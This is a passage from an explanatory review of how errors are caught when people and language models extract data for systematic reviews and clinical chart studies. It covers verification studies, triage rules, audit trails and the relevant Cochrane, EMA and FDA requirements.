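Extraction done entirely by people also leaves many errors. Gartlehner, citing older studies of systematic reviews, gives error ranges of 34% to 36% for one extractor working alone, 16% to 24% for one extractor with a second person verifying, and 14% to 16% for two independent extractors. The studies counted errors differently, so the ranges are only a rough guide, but they suggest that verifying a person's draft gives most of the benefit of two independent extractions. The next section describes one of these studies, the Data Abstraction Assistant trial.

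Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, measured how a second person's involvement affects errors. They randomly assigned 100 postgraduate students, mostly in master's and doctoral programmes, to extract data from either ten published trials of drugs or ten of other treatments. The students then switched to the other kind of trial, and a round of double-checking followed. For each two-by-two table, they extracted the numbers of people in each group who did and did not have a given side effect.

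Before double-checking, 64.7% of drug trials and 59.9% of the other trials had at least one error. Double-checking reduced these rates by about a third, to 44.9% and 39.5%.

These rates are per trial, so they can't be compared with the 9% and 11% of data elements in the six reviews. Students may also do worse than experienced reviewers, and articles often report side effects less clearly than main outcomes. The trial compared results before and after double-checking, so it can't show whether independent extraction is better than verification. Zhu and colleagues suggest considering a third extractor. By the arithmetic above, a third person would help if the remaining errors were individual slips, but much less if something in the articles had led both students to the same mistake.

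### A language model as the second extractor

*ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues, January 2025) was an early attempt to use an LLM as one of the two extractors. It covered 11 published trials of exercise to prevent falls. Two people had already extracted the data independently and agreed on the values. Two researchers then put the same 22 questions about each trial to ChatGPT-4o from separate accounts, producing 484 answers.

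The researchers set in advance the thresholds the model had to meet. For it to qualify as a "second reviewer", 80% to 99% of its answers had to be correct and less than 10% false. To work alone, it had to answer every question completely correctly. It got 92.4% right and gave false information in 5.2%, so it qualified as a second reviewer.

The test measured the model's accuracy against a finished human dataset. Nobody paired the model with a single extractor and counted the errors left after adjudication. A second extractor is useful to the extent that it is right where the first is wrong. The overall accuracy of 92.4% doesn't measure that, because the model could have passed even if it failed on the same questions as the human extractor.

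The model was weakest where an article didn't report the requested information. Its two sets of answers agreed 98.2% of the time when the information was there and 77.2% when it wasn't. The researchers had tried to prevent invented answers by first asking the model whether the trial had collected the data, but it still made some up. A human extractor who correctly writes "not reported" would disagree with an invented value, so separate extraction should expose this kind of error well.

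Jensen and colleagues compare ChatGPT-4o's 5.2% error rate favourably with older human error rates of 17.7% and 14.5%. The comparison is too generous to the model, because the 5.2% excludes answers that missed some or all of the information. With those included, 7.6% of its answers were wrong or incomplete. The human figures also come from a different study with different material. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, and the study is mainly useful as an example of how researchers came to describe LLMs as second reviewers. Oami and colleagues note that most evaluations of this kind used one model, a small dataset or a single run.

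### Copilot and patient records

In July 2026, Schwartz and colleagues published a comparison based on the records of 26 patients who had received low-dose radiotherapy for osteoarthritis. Two reviewers independently read the notes and recorded pain scores from 0 to 10 and improvement scores from 0 to 4, then agreed on a final set. They did this before seeing Microsoft Copilot's extraction of the same scores.

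Copilot matched the reviewers on 72 of 78 pain scores (92%) and 49 of 52 improvement scores (94%). The other six pain scores differed by one or two points, and the other three improvement scores by one category. The paper calls all of these differences minor, but two points out of ten is not obviously minor in a study of pain relief.

Copilot also found a pain score that both reviewers had initially missed, in a follow-up note that mentioned it in an unusual way. One such case in 130 values is too few to estimate how often a machine used as an extra check on two reviewers would catch an omission. The reviewers had worked without Copilot's output, so trusting the machine could not have caused them to miss the score.

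The paper reports a reduction from about 30 minutes per patient to two, but the 30 minutes covered careful reading and double-checking, while the two covered running Copilot and a few seconds of oversight per patient. The notes came to about 250 pages, or almost ten per patient, which is too much to check in a few seconds. Copilot's supporting snippets would speed up checking the values it found, but a reviewer would still have to read the notes to find any scores it missed. A properly verified draft would save less time than the paper reports, and the study didn't measure how much.

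### A comparison with a newer model

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a protocol posted in June, plans to repeat much of the six-review comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 100 published trials involving children in Canada. On one team, one person will extract the data and another will verify them. On the other team, a person will verify Claude's draft. The researchers will collect 70 items per trial but analyze only 44 of them, 4,400 in all, so that one mistake doesn't also count against the items that depend on it.

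A senior researcher will adjudicate without knowing which team used Claude. The person who verifies the draft will remove phrases that could reveal this, such as an explanation of why Claude gave a median instead of a mean. Under the protocol, the adjudicator won't check values on which the two teams agree, so shared errors will again go uncounted.

The researchers will have both Claude's original draft and the verified version. With a reference standard for every field, they could count the errors the verifier corrected, missed and introduced, and so calculate *d* and *f* directly. But under the protocol, they will compare the original draft with the reference standard only where the two finished tables disagree. When a verifier corrects an error, the finished tables will usually agree, so this comparison will leave out most successful corrections.

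The researchers are keeping the drafts mainly to test whether Claude can find its own errors when asked to check its work. They will also repeat the extraction for 25 trials after a week and after a month to see how stable the output is.

### What evidence-synthesis guidance requires

Cochrane requires two people to extract outcome data independently for a systematic review, and review authors must decide in advance how to resolve disagreements. Using two people is meant to reduce mistakes and to stop one person's biases from influencing which data enter the review. Review authors must also compare the size and direction of each effect in the finished review with the original report. This check can catch a result with its sign reversed, whether a person or a machine entered it.

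Read literally, the requirement for two people rules out both a machine draft checked by a person and independent extraction by one person and a machine, at least for outcome data. Two people extracting the data, with the machine as an extra check, would meet it. The standards are less strict about study characteristics, such as the setting or the participants' ages, so they leave more room there for the first two arrangements.

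In November 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that publish systematic reviews set out a shared position on AI in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Review authors may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They must use it with human oversight and remain responsible for the result. When AI extracts data, they should report the tool, its version, the date and purpose of its use, their justification for using it and any steps they took to verify its output.

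The position statement doesn't specify how many people must check a value, or whether they should decide on a value themselves before seeing the machine's. Two reviews could both report "human oversight" even if one person glanced through a finished table in the first, while two people extracted everything before seeing the machine's output in the second.

The statement builds on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three papers with recommendations for people who build, evaluate and use these tools. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz say that a person must verify the output for uses such as drafting text. Data extraction is among the uses that require validation within the review, meaning that review authors should test whether the tool performs well enough on their own material. A tool that performed well on another team's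 drug trials might not do so in a review of bereavement support.

Validating an extraction tool is easy to confuse with verifying the values it extracts. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by the software vendor Nested Knowledge, says that RAISE recommends human review of LLM output for invented and missing data. For its own extraction tool, the company lets an expert either verify every value or validate the tool as adequate. A team that only validates the tool may end up with many values that nobody has checked.

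Testing the tool alone gives an estimate of *e*. If people then verify the draft, the error in the finished table also depends on *d* and *f*, so a pilot would have to include the reviewers and record what they change. Even with all three numbers, authors would have no agreed standard for what level of performance is good enough. Flemyng and Lenkewitz acknowledge this lack of consensus and point to CESAR, a Cochrane project that will evaluate automated and partly automated methods within real reviews. Its protocol appeared in April 2026.

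## What reviewers are shown and which fields they are asked to check

The number of errors a reviewer catches depends partly on what the screen shows. For the breast cancer report, a typical review screen would show the report on one side, with a phrase highlighted, and the list of fields on the other. Next to the field for the size of the invasive tumour, the reviewer sees the machine's value, 31, and can accept it, edit it, or reject it if the document doesn't support it. A rejected field becomes empty or "not documented", depending on the tool.

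Many teams also limit which fields a person has to look at. Errors in fields that nobody opens stay uncorrected, so the rule for selecting fields affects how many errors remain.

### What a source link saves and what it hides

The highlighted phrase links the value to the passage it came from, which mainly saves reviewers from searching for it. While designing EndoExtract, Li and colleagues watched two research assistants, who needed four or five steps to open a report through a remote connection and a series of shared folders. Some reports ran to 2,000 words. The assistants found that long sessions of comparing text with a spreadsheet tired them and made mistakes more likely. Software can open the report and highlight the phrase for them.

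Commercial tools for published studies also link extracted values to their sources. Elicit advertises that every value it extracts is one click away from the quote, table or figure that supports it, so that checking doesn't use up the time the software saves.

But the link leads only to the passage the software chose. A highlight on just "31 mm" would leave out the words that show what was measured.

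A passage elsewhere that contradicts the extracted value is harder to notice. In the example, the HER2 result was borderline and a further test was to follow. Suppose a separate addendum arrives a week later and reports that the further test was positive. The draft still gives "equivocal", with a link to the sentence in the original report. That sentence supports the value, so a reviewer who reads nothing else has no reason to change it.

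Links also help little with omissions, since "not documented" has no passage to highlight. An empty evidence panel is more useful for the draft's other error, recording lymphovascular invasion as "absent", because a reviewer should be suspicious of a definite value with no supporting passage.

The link also has to point to a particular version of the document. Jap, Saldanha and colleagues point out in *Response to ‘Increasing value and reducing waste in data extraction’* (2018) that a table can appear on different pages in two PDFs of the same article, so a page number alone may send a reviewer to the wrong page.

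### The Data Abstraction Assistant trial

Before LLMs were in common use, researchers ran a trial of source links with people extracting data from published studies. The trial's protocol, *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, describes software that shows an article beside the extraction form. Extractors can mark the location of a passage in the article and copy its text into the form.

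In the trial reported in *Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction* (Tianjing Li, 2025), 52 participants worked in 26 pairs, each with a more experienced member who had published at least three systematic reviews. Each pair extracted data from six articles, two by each of three methods, in random order. In two of the methods, the less experienced person filled in the form and the more experienced one verified it, with the software in one method and without it in the other. The third method was independent double extraction without the software. The researchers scored the finished forms against an answer key from two experienced reviewers.

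The final results appeared in 2019:

| Method | Fields wrong | Time per article |
|---|---|---|
| Verification with source links | 17% | 20 minutes longer than ordinary verification |
| Ordinary verification | 16% | shortest |
| Independent double extraction | 15% | about 66 minutes longer than ordinary verification |

The links did not reduce errors. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an error were 8% higher with links than without, though the confidence interval (1% lower to 17% higher) includes zero. The odds were 12% higher with links than with independent extraction, and that interval (3% to 22% higher) excludes zero. The differences are small in practice. *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, an earlier account of the same trial by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, reports a median of 121 items per form, so a difference of one percentage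 point is about one item per article.

The extra 20 minutes is a rough estimate, with an interval of one to 40 minutes, and the earlier account reported no difference in time between the two kinds of verification. Some of the extra time probably went on placing the pins. An LLM can supply the links, so a team using a machine draft might not need to spend that time.

It is less clear why easier access to the source didn't help the verifiers catch more mistakes. The trial counted omissions as errors, and an omitted item has no pin. Some verifiers may also have read only the pinned passages. The trial scored finished forms rather than what each verifier noticed, so its results can't show whether either explanation is right. They do suggest that links should not be relied on to improve accuracy.

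### Genuine quotations for the wrong claim

A link can also lead to a real passage that doesn't support the value. Hooman, Nigam and colleagues examined this problem in patient records in *VERGE* (September 2026). Their system reads primary care notes for adults under 50 in Dallas and decides whether each note documents a family history of bowel cancer or any of six symptoms that can be early signs of it, such as rectal bleeding. The reference standard was one clinician's labels for 4,033 note-finding pairs.

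A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, drafts a yes or no for each finding and quotes its evidence. An ordinary program checks whether the quoted words appear in the note. The same model then checks whether the passage supports the finding in this patient at the right time. A "no" usually has no quotation, so the system searches the note for signs that the finding was present. Answers that fail go through up to five rounds of correction, and any still unresolved go to a person.

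The system flagged 367 answers. In 222 of them, the evidence failed the clinical test. Only eight had evidence with no basis in the note, and another 46 had a quotation that matched the text only loosely. In one case, the draft recorded abdominal pain but accurately quoted a passage describing rectal bleeding, with bright red blood after a hard bowel movement.

These are the system's own flags, not confirmed errors, and the original answer was left unchanged in 226 of the 367 cases. But 222 is so much larger than eight that misused evidence was very probably the more common failure. A low rate of invented data, such as the 1.0% that Elicit reports from a preprint trial, is therefore only partly reassuring. A reviewer who clicks a link and finds the quoted words has confirmed that the passage exists, but still has to decide whether it justifies the value in that field.

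### Models that check other models

A language model can make part of that judgement, as it does in VERGE. The accuracy figures that Hooman and colleagues report for VERGE imply that about 360 of the 4,033 draft answers were wrong. The checking process corrected 98 of these, a detection rate of about 27%, and changed 35 right answers to wrong ones, a false-correction rate of about 1%. About 297 answers, or 7.4%, were wrong after checking.

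The checker was a small model reviewing its own drafts. A stronger one might do better, although a larger model did worse at the harder task of checking a whole table at once. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a table that a person had extracted from ten documents about health and spatial planning, and asked it to compare the table with the sources. The model described the table as accurate and proposed 38 additions to the key findings. The human reviewer thought eight of them might add something.

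The researchers then planted errors in the table and repeated the check with a prompt that stressed careful comparison. They changed some publication dates, put random sentences in a few cells, and swapped two columns and some rows. The model found two of the 39 planted errors. It missed all the swapped rows and columns, which had put wrong text in 40 cells (the total of 39 evidently doesn't count every cell separately), and cited page numbers as the source of the supposedly correct text in those cells.

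The test was deliberately simple. The researchers gave a now-old model five documents at a time and one prompt for the whole job. A current model that compared one value with one document at a time would probably find more. But a checker can cite a page number without having compared anything with that page.

A newer study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026), used stronger models on a different task. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory about European heart disease guidelines. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim in the answers against passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini rejected. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four methods for retrieving the passages.

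The researchers examined all 606 claims that the checker rejected on its first pass. Fewer than half (284) were real errors. Another 235 agreed with the guideline, so the checker was wrong to reject them. Most of the rest were correct according to another source or a different version of the guideline. A single run of the checker caught 36% to 41% of the errors the researchers had confirmed, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%.

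Correction also introduced errors. Rewriting caused 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the researchers traced in the final answers, in some cases after the checker had rejected a correct claim. If a team lets a model correct a machine draft automatically, the human reviewer may receive a draft with errors that the first model never made. Having the checker flag values without changing them would avoid this.

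### EndoExtract and triage by field type

A team with thousands of records may not have time to check every value by hand, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. EndoExtract, which Li and colleagues published in January 2026, chooses by type of field. The research assistants they observed trusted numbers such as the dimensions of the womb but doubted language that called for clinical judgement. The system therefore requires a person to review only five interpretive fields, such as the type of endometriosis and whether deep disease affects the bowel. More than 150 other fields go through automatically, though users can open and edit them.

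Users can upload up to 5,000 reports, leave the software to process them, and review the five fields later in a single table. The designers separated extraction from review because the assistants found sustained checking tiring. One click opens the original PDF with the supporting sentences highlighted, so the reviewer can see the surrounding text. The designers left out confidence scores because they thought users would constantly be weighing them up.

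In a workshop, four people with relevant expertise, including a specialist sonographer and a clinical research coordinator, tried EndoExtract on one report. The highlighting made the interpretive fields easier to check, and one participant thought it let users skim some sections instead of checking every item. Li and colleagues warned that on-screen cues can be falsely reassuring, and that users may skim important fields and miss errors. EndoExtract has no feature to prevent that yet. The same participant preferred a blank to an unsupported value, and asked the designers to mark blanks clearly so that users wouldn't have to look for them.

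The workshop didn't measure how many errors reviewers caught. Numbers were still laborious to verify because reviewers had to work out which part of the report each one belonged to. This casts doubt on the triage rule, since the fields that the system lets through may be harder to check than the designers assumed.

A bigger problem is that the rule is based on which fields the assistants trusted, and those may not be the fields the model gets right. The EndoExtract paper describes the automatic fields as quantitative, but most of the fields in the group's accuracy study were categorical, the type on which the same model did worst. If EndoExtract uses a similar schema, most of the fields that skip review are categorical too. At the model's overall accuracy of 86%, 150 unreviewed fields per patient would contain about 21 errors.

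Triage by field type has the advantage of being predictable. A team can measure the model's accuracy on each field in a pilot and require review where it is low. But the rule doesn't adjust for an unusual report, such as one whose formatting causes the model to make errors throughout. A reviewer who sees only five fields might not realise that the whole record needs attention.

### Triage by confidence and by disagreement

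Other rules use signs of uncertainty in the model's output for a particular value. The simplest is to have the model generate a confidence score with each value and send low-scoring values to a person. But the score is also generated text, and it can be high for a wrong answer. If the model extracts the total extent of disease as the tumour size, the value 31 may not get a low score, because the source text states that number clearly.

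Hooman and colleagues looked for missed findings among the "no" answers using a less direct measure, which estimates how close the model came to generating the opposite answer. It flagged 571 "no" answers, of which 53 (9.3%) were misses. Judging from the study's overall figures, about 5% of the unflagged "no" answers were also wrong. A flagged answer was therefore less than twice as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, and about three quarters of the misses were among the unflagged answers. When the system rechecked the flagged answers, it recovered five missed findings and added 35 false ones.

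A team can also run several models, or one model several times, and have people check the values that differ between runs. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) applies this approach to choosing trials for a systematic review, a step before data extraction. Several agents, each a language model with its own instructions, label every candidate trial "yes", "no" or "maybe". If they disagree, another agent sends them follow-up questions and they vote again, for a limited number of rounds. The system automatically accepts a unanimous "yes" or "no". A person decides if the agents still disagree or all answer "maybe".

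The follow-up questions reduce the number of trials that people have to read, but they may also hide errors. An agent that was right at first can change its answer to match the others, and then no person checks the trial. Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct when all the agents run on the same model, since they may share its mistakes.

The cardiology study offers some evidence that disagreement between models helps identify errors, although it tested question answering rather than data extraction. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, and it disputed 11. Without seeing either model's verdict, a doctor then reviewed the 11 disputed claims and 89 randomly chosen claims that both models had accepted. Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 others (2.2%).

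There were so few disputed claims that their true error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 57%, but they were clearly more likely to be wrong than the undisputed ones. At an error rate of 2.2%, the 289 undisputed claims would still contain six or seven errors, twice as many as the disputed claims. Someone who read only the disputed claims would find errors efficiently but miss about two thirds of them. GPT-5.4 had also written the original answers, so it may have missed some of its own errors.

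VERGE sent even less to human reviewers. After five rounds, only 61 of the 4,033 answers (1.5%) were unresolved and went to human review, a small share that Hooman and colleagues present as a strength. However, about 297 final answers were wrong, so even if all 61 were among them and reviewers corrected every one, about 236 errors would remain in answers that nobody had to check.

MSK-MATCH, a system for prescreening patients for breast cancer trials, resolved 61.9% of cases automatically and passed the other 38.1% to people. It showed reviewers the AI's explanations for those cases, which cut screening time from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. Rosenthal (2025), in *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening*, reports that the combined workflow performed at least as well as people or the AI alone.

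At those rates, 100 cases would take about 27 minutes of human work instead of 33 hours. Part of the saving comes from triage, and most of the rest comes from reading the explanation instead of the chart. In 43 seconds, a person can read a short explanation and perhaps the passage it cites, but can't search a cancer patient's records for something the system overlooked, even though these are the cases it couldn't resolve alone. That may be acceptable in prescreening if staff check eligibility again before enrolling anyone, but a patient the system wrongly rules out may never get a second check.

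### When triage leaves fewer errors than full review

Checking fewer fields can produce a more accurate table if reviewers check them better. In a hypothetical project with 10,000 fields, 520 are wrong. A triage rule accepts 7,000 fields unread, and these contain 70 errors. The other 3,000 contain 450 errors and go to reviewers, who catch 80% of them. The final table has 160 errors, 70 in the unread fields and 90 that reviewers missed.

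If the reviewers instead check all 10,000 fields and catch 65% of the errors, 182 remain. Triage leaves 22 fewer errors and requires less than a third as much checking.

The result depends on the assumption that reviewers catch a larger share of errors when they have less to check. This is plausible because, in the same total time, they could spend more than three times as long on each field, and they would find an error in about one field in seven instead of one in 19. Small changes to the other figures can also reverse the result.

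| Change to the example | Errors left after triage | Errors left after full review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 182 |
| Full review also catches 80% | 160 | 104 |
| The unread fields contain 110 of the 520 errors | 192 | 182 |
| Reviewers spoil 1% of the right values they check | about 186 | about 277 |

If reviewers detect errors equally well under both methods and never change a correct value to a wrong one, full review always leaves fewer errors than triage, because it gives them a chance to catch the 70 errors that triage leaves unreviewed. In the original example, full review leaves fewer errors if its detection rate is above about 69%, or if the triage reviewers' rate is below about 75%.

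Reviewers see 2,550 correct values under triage and 9,480 under full review, so triage gives them fewer chances to replace a correct value with a wrong one. Comparing the two methods only on missed errors may therefore understate the benefit of triage for a team whose reviewers often make this mistake.

The number of errors in the unread fields is the hardest figure to know because nobody looks at those fields in normal work. In this example, triage loses its advantage once they contain 98 errors instead of 70, an error rate of 1.4% instead of 1.0%. A team could check a random sample, but a small one couldn't reliably distinguish between these rates. In a sample of 300 unread fields, the team would expect to find three errors at 1.0% and about four at 1.4%.

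## How corrections are made and recorded

If a reviewer changes a tumour size from 31 to 18 and the software overwrites the old value, the team can no longer tell that the draft was wrong, who noticed, or whether other patients' records might contain the same mistake. An audit trail keeps that information. Regulators expect one in many drug trials, but a team doing an academic chart study or a systematic review can often decide for itself whether to keep one.

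### One value from draft to lock

Suppose the extraction model in the breast cancer study proposes a tumour size of 31 mm from the pathology report. The first reviewer opens the report, sees that 31 mm is the total extent of disease, and marks the field as unresolved while she looks up the study's definition of tumour size. The definition includes only the invasive part, so she enters 18 mm and gives her reason. A second reviewer checks this value against the report and confirms it. Eight weeks later, the data manager locks the dataset, which makes it read-only for the analysis.

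The audit trail for this one field might look as follows.

| Time (UTC) | Who or what acted | Old value | New value | Reason | Source passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 09:12 | Extraction model 2.1, prompt 7 | none | 31 | first draft | "total extent of disease 31 mm" |
| 5 May, 14:03 | Reviewer A | 31 | 31 | unresolved: 31 mm may include in situ disease | "total extent of disease 31 mm" |
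| 5 May, 14:06 | Reviewer A | 31 | 18 | extraction error: field asks for invasive size only | "Invasive ductal carcinoma, grade II, 18 mm" |
| 6 May, 10:20 | Reviewer B | 18 | 18 | correction confirmed | "Invasive ductal carcinoma, grade II, 18 mm" |
| 30 June, 16:00 | Data manager | 18 | 18 | dataset locked, version 1 | none |

Three of the five entries leave the value unchanged. A log that recorded only changes would omit them, and there would be no record of the second reviewer's check.

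The source passage in the first entry shows how the error arose. If the model also extracted the total extent of disease for twenty other patients, the team can find those patients by searching for that phrase, then correct both the values and the prompt.

The model and prompt versions matter because a model can change while its name stays the same. In the lung disease study described earlier, the hospital's gateway didn't return the version. A team in this position can record only the model name it requested and the date. The prompt number should link to the exact text the model received, including the field definitions, and to settings such as temperature. The team also needs a saved copy of the pathology report, because the hospital may later replace it with an amended one.

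### States, queries and escalation

Each field also needs a label for its current state. Five are enough for most projects.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Software supplied the value and nobody has checked it | Tumour size 31, before review |
| Verified | A person compared the value with the source and kept it | Grade 2 |
| Corrected | A person replaced the value with another | Tumour size 18 |
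| Rejected | A person found no support for the value and removed it | Lymphovascular invasion "absent", now "not documented" |
| Unresolved | A person has looked but can't decide yet | HER2 status, with a further test to follow |

A tool with a single "reviewed" box would record verified, corrected and rejected fields the same way, so nobody could count the model's errors afterwards. The "proposed" label matters most in projects that use triage. Fields that no person opened should keep that label in the final dataset, or an analyst may assume that someone checked them.

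The reviewer can't settle the HER2 status from the report alone. If she works at the hospital, she can look for the result of the further test. If she works at a central registry or a drug company, she usually can't, so she sends the hospital a query, a written question attached to the field. "Was in situ hybridisation done, and what was the result?" is a better query than "Please confirm that HER2 is positive", because busy staff may agree with whatever the question suggests. The reply should include the document containing the result.

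If a model correctly extracts "equivocal" from one report, but a document it had not read gives a positive result, the reviewer changes the value to "positive". The reviewer should record the reason as "new document" so that nobody later counts the change as a model error. Extraction errors, changes to a field's definition and reversals of an earlier reviewer's mistake also need their own reason codes. Without a code for reversals, a team can't count the false corrections it caught.

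Sometimes the source document is wrong. If the pathologist had typed 81 instead of 18, the research team should ask the hospital to amend the report rather than quietly enter the figure it thinks is right. Similarly, under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023), the sponsor of a drug trial (the company or institution responsible for it) should not change data that an investigator entered unless the investigator authorises it.

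Reviewers also need someone to turn to when they can't decide, such as a pathologist or the study's lead clinician. Escalating one value can reveal a problem with many others. If two reviewers disagree because they read "tumour size" differently, the team has to rewrite the definition and recheck every value verified under the old one. To find those values, it needs to know which definition applied on each date.

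### Reopening a locked dataset

Suppose an analyst discovers, after the dataset is locked, that the value recorded as a patient's tumour size is actually the total extent of disease. It's safer to create a new version of the dataset than to edit the locked one, because the analyst's earlier results would no longer match the edited data. The team records the correction request, has someone outside the analysis approve it, checks all patients for the same mistake, and locks the corrected dataset as version 2. It keeps version 1, reruns the analysis and reports any difference.

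Reopening can also introduce bias. People tend to look for errors when a result surprises them. If the team rechecks only the patients whose data weaken the result it expected, the dataset can end up skewed even if every correction is right, because similar errors remain in the other patients' data. Rechecking the field for every patient avoids this.

EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) asks drug trial teams to set out in advance how they will finalise a dataset before analysis, and to document that they followed the procedure. E6(R3) is the current version of a standard from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common guidelines for medicines regulators.

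### When the model or the prompt changes

A team may rerun the extraction because a better model has appeared or reviewers found a fault in the prompt. As the Claude 2 experiment showed, a rerun can make new errors in fields that were right the first time. The "verified" label therefore has to be attached to a particular value. If the software attaches it to the field instead, and a rerun replaces a correct 18 with 31, the dataset will contain an unchecked error marked as checked.

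The safest arrangement is to store the new draft beside the reviewed table and have a program compare them.

| What the comparison finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Nobody had checked the old value | Use the new value, marked "proposed" |
| The new value matches the reviewed one | Keep the reviewed value |
| The new value differs from one that a reviewer accepted | Send the field back to a reviewer |
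| The new value repeats an error that a reviewer corrected | Keep the correction and count the error against the new model |
| The field's definition or the source document has changed | Check the field again, whatever the new draft gives |

When the new draft disagrees with a value that a reviewer accepted, either the new model is wrong or the reviewer missed an error. These disagreements can make a rerun worthwhile. Suppose 1,000 reviewed values still contain 29 errors, as in the weaker draft described earlier. A newer model gets 20 of the 1,000 fields wrong, and five of those have the same wrong values as in the reviewed table. If the other errors are all in different fields, the comparison flags 39 fields, and 24 of them are errors that the first review missed. Some of the other 15 may repeat errors that a reviewer already corrected, and the program can filter those out.

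As with separate extraction, the comparison misses errors that both models make. Trivial differences can also make the useful ones hard to find. If the old model wrote "2" for grade and the new one writes "II", every patient will appear on the list unless the program converts both to the same form.

A provision in E6(R3) about trial software in general fits this situation well. When a system changes, the responsible party should validate the change in proportion to the risk and consider both data already collected and new data. A team that tests a new prompt only on next month's patients would overlook the data already collected.

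### Students who maintain a database of cancer trials

*Development and Evaluation of a Human-in-the-Loop Data Curation Training Program* (2026) describes how a programme in California organised checking by a team made up mostly of beginners. Ten undergraduates maintained the data behind LookUpTrials, a tool that helps doctors find cancer trials open at particular hospitals. The data came from public trial listings rather than patient records or published studies.

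None of the students needed a background in clinical trials or informatics, and five had no research experience. Their training covered the basics of cancer trials, how to navigate the registries and hospital websites, and a standard template for the data. They also had written guides and example entries. For each trial they recorded items such as the disease site, phase, eligibility and whether the trial was recruiting at that hospital. They took this information from the hospitals' listings and from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry, which often lacks up-to-date local details.

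Another student then reviewed each student's work. Programme leads checked it again, resolving discrepancies and clarifying ambiguous descriptions. Many of the problems came from the listings, where hospitals used different terms and reported eligibility and recruitment status differently. The programme revised its guides as these problems came up.

Over ten months, the students completed 2,503 entries from five medical centres, including 1,004 from the University of California, San Francisco. Most students worked faster on their latest entries than on their first. Reviewers also needed fewer clarifications per entry over time.

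The programme did not measure accuracy, agreement between students or error rates against a reference standard, so its results show that supervised beginners can produce many entries, but not how many were correct. Faster work could mean more skill or less care, and fewer clarifications could mean that students had learned the rules or that they and their reviewers had stopped noticing difficult cases. An audit trail with the values before and after each check would at least have shown how often the second person changed a value.

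The tool uses AI to summarise and search trials, but the paper doesn't describe students checking machine drafts. Its evidence is about training and supervision, and doesn't show whether the same students would catch errors in a table that software had already filled in.

The listings also changed while the students worked. A trial that was recruiting in January may have closed by June, so an entry can become wrong without anyone making a mistake. Patient records have the same problem when an addendum arrives, but a trial listing can change several times in a year. Users need to see when someone last checked each entry.

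### What the rules require, and of whom

The US rule on electronic records is the oldest of the main texts and is legally binding. *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997), in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), covers electronic records that Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require and those that companies submit to the agency under US drug law. It requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of the entries and actions that create, change or delete a record. A change must not hide the earlier value, and the company must keep the trail for as long as the record.

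Part 11 doesn't require a record of the reason for a change, or of the model and prompt that produced a value. It does require an electronic signature to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or authorship. Companies have long complained that the rule is burdensome, and FDA guidance on its scope notes concerns that some interpretations, including of the audit trail requirements, would raise costs and discourage new technology with little benefit to public health.

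E6(R3) goes further than Part 11 in ways that matter for machine drafts. Systems should document the first entry and any later change, with the reason where appropriate. They should also record workflow actions, which would plausibly include a reviewer accepting a value without editing it. Corrections should name the person or computerised system that made them and be supported by source records made around the time of the original entry.

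The standard applies to interventional trials, in which researchers assign treatments to participants, if the sponsor intends to submit the results to a regulator. Its main part took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025. A second annex, which covers trials such as those that draw on routine health records or registries, takes effect there on 15 January 2027.

The EMA guideline has the most detailed requirements for the audit trail. The trail should record changes to each field, because a record for each page would not show which value changed. It should include the user's name, role and organisation, and ordinary users should not be able to switch it off. Teams should also be able to export the whole trail and look for patterns across patients and hospitals, such as entries made at odd hours.

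The guideline says that data fields "should not be prepopulated or automatically filled in" unless users can't edit them and the software derives them from data already entered, such as body surface area calculated from height and weight. Read literally, this rules out a trial form in which a language model has already entered a value for a person to check.

A trial team could keep the draft outside the form and have a person enter each value after checking it. That might satisfy the guideline's wording, but copying 31 from one window to another protects against errors no better than clicking "accept". The guideline also lets sponsors transcribe paper records with a "validated entry tool", so they might argue that an extraction model qualifies. It includes AI in its scope but leaves AI-specific requirements to a possible future annex. A sponsor would do well to ask the regulator before relying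 on either argument.

The FDA's most relevant text on AI is a draft from January 2025, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. It proposes recommendations for AI that produces data meant to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. One of its examples is processing large sets of real-world data to assess outcomes, so it would probably cover a model that extracts tumour responses from charts for a drug application. It excludes uses, such as internal scheduling, that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

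The draft sets out seven steps. A company defines the question, defines what the model will do, assesses the risk, plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. Oversight and documentation should increase with the risk. For example, the company should expect to do more if the tumour sizes determine which patients count as responding to a drug than if they appear only in a table of background characteristics.

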